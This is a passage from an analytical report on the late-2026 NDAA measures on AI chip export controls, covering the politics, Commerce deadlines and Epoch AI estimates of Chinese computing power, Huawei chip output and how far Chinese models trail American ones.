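The Senate's position is less clear. Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's own text in July, and on December 5 Banks still described passage of "the Senate NDAA" as imminent. If the Senate passed a different text from the House's, the two chambers would have to reconcile the versions in the last weeks of the session. But the House text looks like the product of talks with the Senate. Its table of contents lists a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators from both chambers normally write together, and names one division after Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator.

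The disputes most likely to delay the bill are over the war in Iran and the cost, not chips. The House passed the July version by only 216 to 212, with Democrats overwhelmingly opposed because of the war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats objected to both the war and the cost. Republicans hold fewer than the 60 Senate seats needed to end debate, so they need some Democratic votes. Warren, Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, the third Democratic cosponsor, now have a reason to provide those votes that they lacked in 2025, when the final bill had no chip measure.

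In July, House Republicans arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill for stricter voter identification, to the defense bill, and Trump said he would sign no other legislation until the act reached him. Negotiators have probably dropped it, because none of the nine divisions in the December text carries its name, although it could be in the last division, a catch-all called "Other Matters."

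If Trump kept to that threat, whether the bill became law could depend on when it reached him. A bill he left unsigned would become law after the usual ten days if Congress was still in session. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so he would have to veto the bill to stop it if it reached him by December 22. After that date, he could block it by not signing it. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over the names of military bases and a law on social media, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021.

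The other measures added to the package each give some members a reason to vote for it and others a reason to object. One would ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042. General Motors and Toyota have lobbied for that ban, and the House planned a separate vote on it on December 9. The package also includes bills on water projects and forests.

### Supporters and opponents

Leaders of both parties on the relevant committees support tighter controls, for partly different reasons. According to the transcript Hendrix published, Scott said at the hearing that America must win the global race for artificial intelligence. Warren blamed Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration," who she said stood to make a lot of money from selling out. Johnson could have kept the measures out of the House text, so their inclusion implies that he at least accepted them.

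In August, three right-leaning groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, pressed Johnson to keep the "urgently needed bills" in the final version, saying the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting gaps in the current rules (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Their support matters because House Republicans are more likely to listen to Heritage Action than to Warren. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, also backs all three bills (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

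AI developers who support the controls also have interests at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips, so Amodei isn't neutral, though that doesn't make him wrong.

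The White House has been much quieter about the chip measures than it was in 2025. Banks has made open opposition awkward by presenting the Blackwell ban as the administration's own policy written into law. The review of H200 sales is harder to present that way because it would give Congress a say over licenses that Commerce now grants alone. Trump has defended Huang, whom he compared to Babe Ruth on November 29. News reports on the December text mention no veto threat.

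Nvidia says it has changed its position. On November 30 it said it would support efforts by Congress to limit which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern. Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) calls this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser rules. But two days later ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him as "standing firm" on selling chips to China, and EconoTimes reported his argument that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

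The two positions are compatible, since a company can accept limits in principle and still want them loose enough to allow H200 exports. Nvidia's statement did not endorse any of the three bills. In his written testimony, Huang said that Nvidia would comply with whatever the government decided and that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Nvidia nevertheless lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have legally required something close to that priority.

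Other technology companies also oppose the measures, though their lobbying differs from bill to bill. Chipmakers worry most about tracking, and toolmakers about losing sales in China. Tiahrt, the former Republican congressman, also argues on procedural grounds that Congress should pass a "clean" defense bill. Removing only the chip measures would not produce one, because the bill also covers forests and water projects, but Congress could still reasonably decide that export controls deserve their own debate.

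China objected as soon as the measures entered the Senate package. Chow reported that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, acknowledged that the NDAA is a domestic American bill but rejected "inserting negative content about China" into it. China's next chance to respond comes on January 10, 2027, when the suspension of the affiliates rule ends.

### What Americans told the Reagan Institute

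The Ronald Reagan Institute published its annual defense survey on the day of Huang's Senate hearing. IANS reports two questions about chips:

| Question | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What should US semiconductor trade policy prioritize? | Preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI | 64 percent |
| | Letting American firms sell their technology abroad | 24 percent |
| Should the government strictly limit sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China? | Support | 57 percent |
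| | Oppose | 36 percent |

Banks told a defense forum that over 60 percent of Americans believe the country shouldn't send its highest-end chips to China. That figure fits the first question, but that question asks people to choose between two goals, not whether they support such a policy. It also mentions a Chinese military advantage, which few Americans would want. The second question is closer to his claim, and on that one support falls to 57 percent and opposition rises by half.

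A clear majority still supports strict limits on the best chips. Support for the rest of the package is harder to judge, because neither question covers tracking, rented computing, pressure on allies or older chips such as the H200.

### What Commerce must do after enactment

The Blackwell ban would need little preparation, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already refuses export licenses for those chips. Most of the other provisions depend on rules, lists and negotiations. The dates below assume that the bill becomes law in late December 2026 and that negotiators leave the deadlines in the June amendments unchanged.

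| Date | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| From enactment | Give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing other advanced chips for China | AI Overwatch Act |
| Late March 2027 | List the chipmaking tools and plants to restrict | MATCH Act |
| Late April 2027 | Report on talks with allies | MATCH Act |
| July 2027 | Tell Congress which tracking methods it plans to propose | Chip Security Act |
| Late August 2027, or late October with an extension | Certify which allies have matched American controls | MATCH Act |
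| September 2027 | Propose tracking rules | Chip Security Act |
| December 2027 | Issue the final tracking rule | Chip Security Act |
| Mid-2028 | Blackwell ban expires | AI Overwatch Act |

If negotiators went back to the 150 days in the original MATCH Act, the allies' first deadline would move up to late May. Commerce must also issue the license requirement for remote access, and it can build on its November rule to do so. News reports give no date for that requirement.

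BIS would start this work during a busy winter. It has to decide what to do about the affiliates rule by January 10, read comments on the remote access rule after January 19, and handle license applications from data centers before February 17. The June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) also directs Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments on the tracking requirement, and any of them could slow Commerce down.

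Agencies often miss deadlines that Congress sets. If the new duties fall under the 2018 export control law, outsiders would find it hard to sue over a late rule, because that law shields BIS from most such challenges. Enforcing the deadlines would then be mostly up to congressional committees, through hearings and BIS's budget.

### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats take control of those committees in January, and Warren will chair Senate Banking. If the new majority opposed a chip sale, its leaders could schedule a vote to block it, so the AI Overwatch Act's lack of a fast track would matter less than under leaders who supported the president. The measure would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it.

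If the defense bill failed in December, the chip measures would expire with this Congress and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. That might not help opponents much, because the last obstacle in 2026 was the Banking chairman's consent, and the next chairman is an original cosponsor of the AI Overwatch Act. But the sponsors would lose time. Unless Congress revived the fiscal 2027 bill early in the new year, as it did in January 2008 after President Bush rejected that year's version, the next defense bill would probably not pass until December 2027. Until then, the administration could change its chip policy by regulation.

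The bipartisan agreement may also be harder to maintain on AI issues beyond China. Warren told the hearing that she would fight in the coming Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." Scott wants American companies to lead that development, and many Republicans who voted for chip controls would not vote for domestic limits on AI.

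## What the restrictions have done to Chinese AI

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will add less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months on most measures. Whether the controls have slowed China therefore depends on whether one looks at the chips it has, the chips it makes or the models it trains.

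### Computing power in China and the United States

In November 2026, Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China (Cottier and Bye 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The researchers counted the cooling units at each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

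SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Even the top of the range for Horinger is an eighth of that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but is short of good chips.

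The national figures are less lopsided. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to customs and production data that Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would raise it to about 8 percent.

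According to Epoch AI's smuggling study, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted chips would equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources, not counting smuggled chips.

| Source of China's AI computing power, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 35 percent |
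| Nvidia H20s bought legally before April 2025 | 220,000 | 12 percent |
| Chinese chips and other legal imports | About 980,000 | 53 percent |

Foreign factories also supplied much of what is counted in the last row. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs, according to Cottier and Bye. A 910C has two main dies and a 910B has one, so those chips needed about 2.4 million dies. TSMC reportedly made more than 2 million for Huawei through Sophgo, and even if many failed in packaging, the rest could account for most of the total. China's computing power at the end of 2025 came largely from evasion and from chips the rules had once allowed, and much less from what Chinese factories could make alone.

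### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI compared the two companies in September 2026. The totals below are its median estimates, and the price of Huawei's chip is an assumption.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined computing power | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
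| Trillion 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 gigabytes per second | 8,000 gigabytes per second |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

On paper, Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature, though Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 for Nvidia.

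The table also helps explain which jobs Chinese companies give to Huawei's chips. Per dollar, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's chip but has the same memory bandwidth. Training depends more on arithmetic and answering users more on bandwidth, so Huawei's chips are at a large disadvantage for training and a much smaller one for serving users.

High bandwidth memory is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory that China can produce in quantity. About a third, or 510,000, depend on foreign high bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

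Factories are the other limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's newer dies, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does for Nvidia's latest chip. Defects also force Huawei to keep its dies small. If a process leaves $D$ defects per square centimeter, the share of dies of area $A$ that have none is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Huawei made the 950's die smaller than the 910C's (400 square millimeters instead of 665), probably so that a larger share of dies would be free of defects. At an illustrative rate of 0.3 defects per square centimeter, 30 percent of dies would be free of defects at the smaller size, compared with 14 percent at the larger. In choosing the smaller size, Huawei gave up performance on each chip. Epoch AI expects the company to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

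In a Hudson Institute paper, David Feith cites an even lower estimate for Huawei of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. That is about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Actual shipments support the higher count of chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as a year earlier, according to *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese-made AI cards sold in 2025, according to the same article. Even if the other Chinese companies together matched Huawei's computing power, the total would be under 8 percent of Nvidia's.

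On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words) in a two-hour sample. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and text then appeared at about 138 tokens a second. Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but DeepSeek chose the two hours, and the system had already processed and stored most of the input, which shortens the wait before an answer begins.

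The announcement concerned only serving a model. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia and had no current plans to train on them. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so the schedule depends on Huawei's production. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

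Training on Huawei's chips is possible. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it did the whole main training run of a 505-billion-parameter model on Ascend 910Bs. However, TSMC made dies for the 910B, so the training run relied partly on Taiwanese manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

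### How far Chinese models trail

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured the gap by finding the first closed model to reach Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached it 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

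The gap in days depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. The comparison also uses public release dates, and American labs may have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models.

Other estimates are mostly larger. Another index, from Epoch AI, shows open-weight models trailing by an average of four months since January 2026. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. A lab can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

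### Why the model gap is smaller than the computing gap

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Labs need less computing power each year to reach a given level, because chips multiply and methods improve. If the two together make effective computing power grow by a factor of $g$ a year, a lab with $r$ times less of it is behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\log r}{\log g}$$

Wang says the United States has about seven times China's computing power. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, a round number for illustration, that difference would put China about ten months behind, which is roughly the gap on secret tests. Raschka's figure of three months would mean the United States had only 1.8 times China's computing power, so something else must be narrowing the gap on the public tests.

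One possibility is that a lab can concentrate its chips on one model. Running 81,000 H100s for 90 days would give about 175 million chip-hours, more than 60 times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. On this view, the shortage limits how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve.

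Chinese labs have also reduced the computing their models need. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that these labs build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the computing needed to relate each word to the rest of a long text, and another Chinese lab, Z.ai, has adopted it. American labs can also copy published methods, so efficiency alone gives China no lasting advantage.

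The remaining explanations involve American resources. Smuggled and rented chips give Chinese labs more computing power than official sales alone would provide, and distillation lets them learn from models that others paid to develop. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, credits these sources with keeping Chinese models close to American ones.

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
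|---|---|---|
| One training run needs few of a country's chips | Chinese labs match American models but serve far fewer customers | China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue |
| Chinese labs are more efficient | Outsiders get similar results from the published methods and the same number of chips | Some Chinese labs have adopted each other's methods |
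| Distillation | The gap widens soon after American labs block the accounts | American labs report millions of suspicious exchanges |
| Smuggled and rented chips | The gap widens some months after those supplies shrink | Several large cases, mostly unproved |
| Public tests flatter Chinese models | The gap is wider on secret tests | It was about four months wider |

The revenue figure is ambiguous because Chinese firms may also charge less or have customers who are less willing to pay. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert (2026) was surprised that the difference in computing power had not widened the gap between closed and open models. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, which fits the explanation that customers are less willing to pay.

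The next year should provide a partial test. Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, rentals and distillation at about the same time in November, so the effects will be hard to separate, though they should arrive at different times. Blocked accounts stop supplying answers for distillation immediately, large rentals without a license are supposed to end on February 17, and smuggled chips already in China will keep running for years. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

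### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the controls pushed China to build the industry that Washington feared. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces this to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and Chinese technology companies saw that they could lose a foreign supplier overnight. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in October 2025 that Chinese chips had started to run popular models and were beginning to train some.

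Beijing wanted its own chips well before the AI chip restrictions. It set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy the next year. It kept to that goal when Washington eased the restrictions, discouraging purchases of the H20 and admitting few H200s. If Beijing had mainly wanted American chips, it would have bought heavily while it could.

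The controls could still have sped up China's effort to replace American AI chips with its own, though the evidence is stronger for software than for production. DeepSeek has spent scarce engineering time making its models run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it would have had less reason to do if it could buy all the Nvidia Blackwells it wanted. That work makes Ascend chips more useful to every other Chinese developer. Huawei's production is limited by shortages of memory and good factories rather than by demand, so extra orders would not get it many more chips this year.

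### Military use of American chips

BIS justifies the controls mainly by the danger of military use, but there is little public evidence of such use. The most direct evidence comes from purchase records. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, in public records of Chinese military purchases made before the October 2022 controls. In January 2024, Reuters reported that tender documents showed Chinese military bodies and restricted universities buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the controls began.

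The evidence about larger quantities of chips concerns who bought them or how they were shipped, and doesn't establish how they were used after they arrived. Prosecutors say that one of Shuwei Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems, and the Pentagon lists Tencent and Alibaba as military companies. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 450 chips.

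American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that the distinction between civilian and military buyers is effectively meaningless, because China's policy of military-civil fusion directs companies to share technology with the armed forces. The policy is a good reason to distrust a buyer's promises, but not evidence that a particular cluster did military work. Militaries keep such work secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. A military laboratory could also download a model like Kimi and run it on a modest number of chips, which limits what controls on large clusters can prevent.

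### How China would have done without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them. The United States might have led by a wide margin anyway, because its companies spend so much more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year. China's falling share of the world's computing power could therefore be due as much to American spending as to the controls.

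Money doesn't explain everything, though. If Alibaba spent half of that $53 billion on B300s at $40,000 each, it would get about 660,000 chips, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of China had at the end of 2025. Companies asked BIS for permission to send China 3.4 million chips, but some may have expected approval for only a fraction of what they requested. Smuggled chips sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described shortages. These facts make it very likely that the controls have reduced China's computing power, but they don't show by how much.

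The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster built from the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China, would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. With B30As, Chinese labs could have trained models at close to American prices. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

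The effect on models is much harder to infer. A three-month gap could mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese labs would otherwise have been level or ahead. With more chips, those labs might also have put less effort into efficiency, in which case some of the lost computing power made little difference to them. China's record since 2022 also does not show what fully enforced controls would do, because about a third of its computing power at the end of 2025 had been smuggled and its labs could legally rent more abroad.
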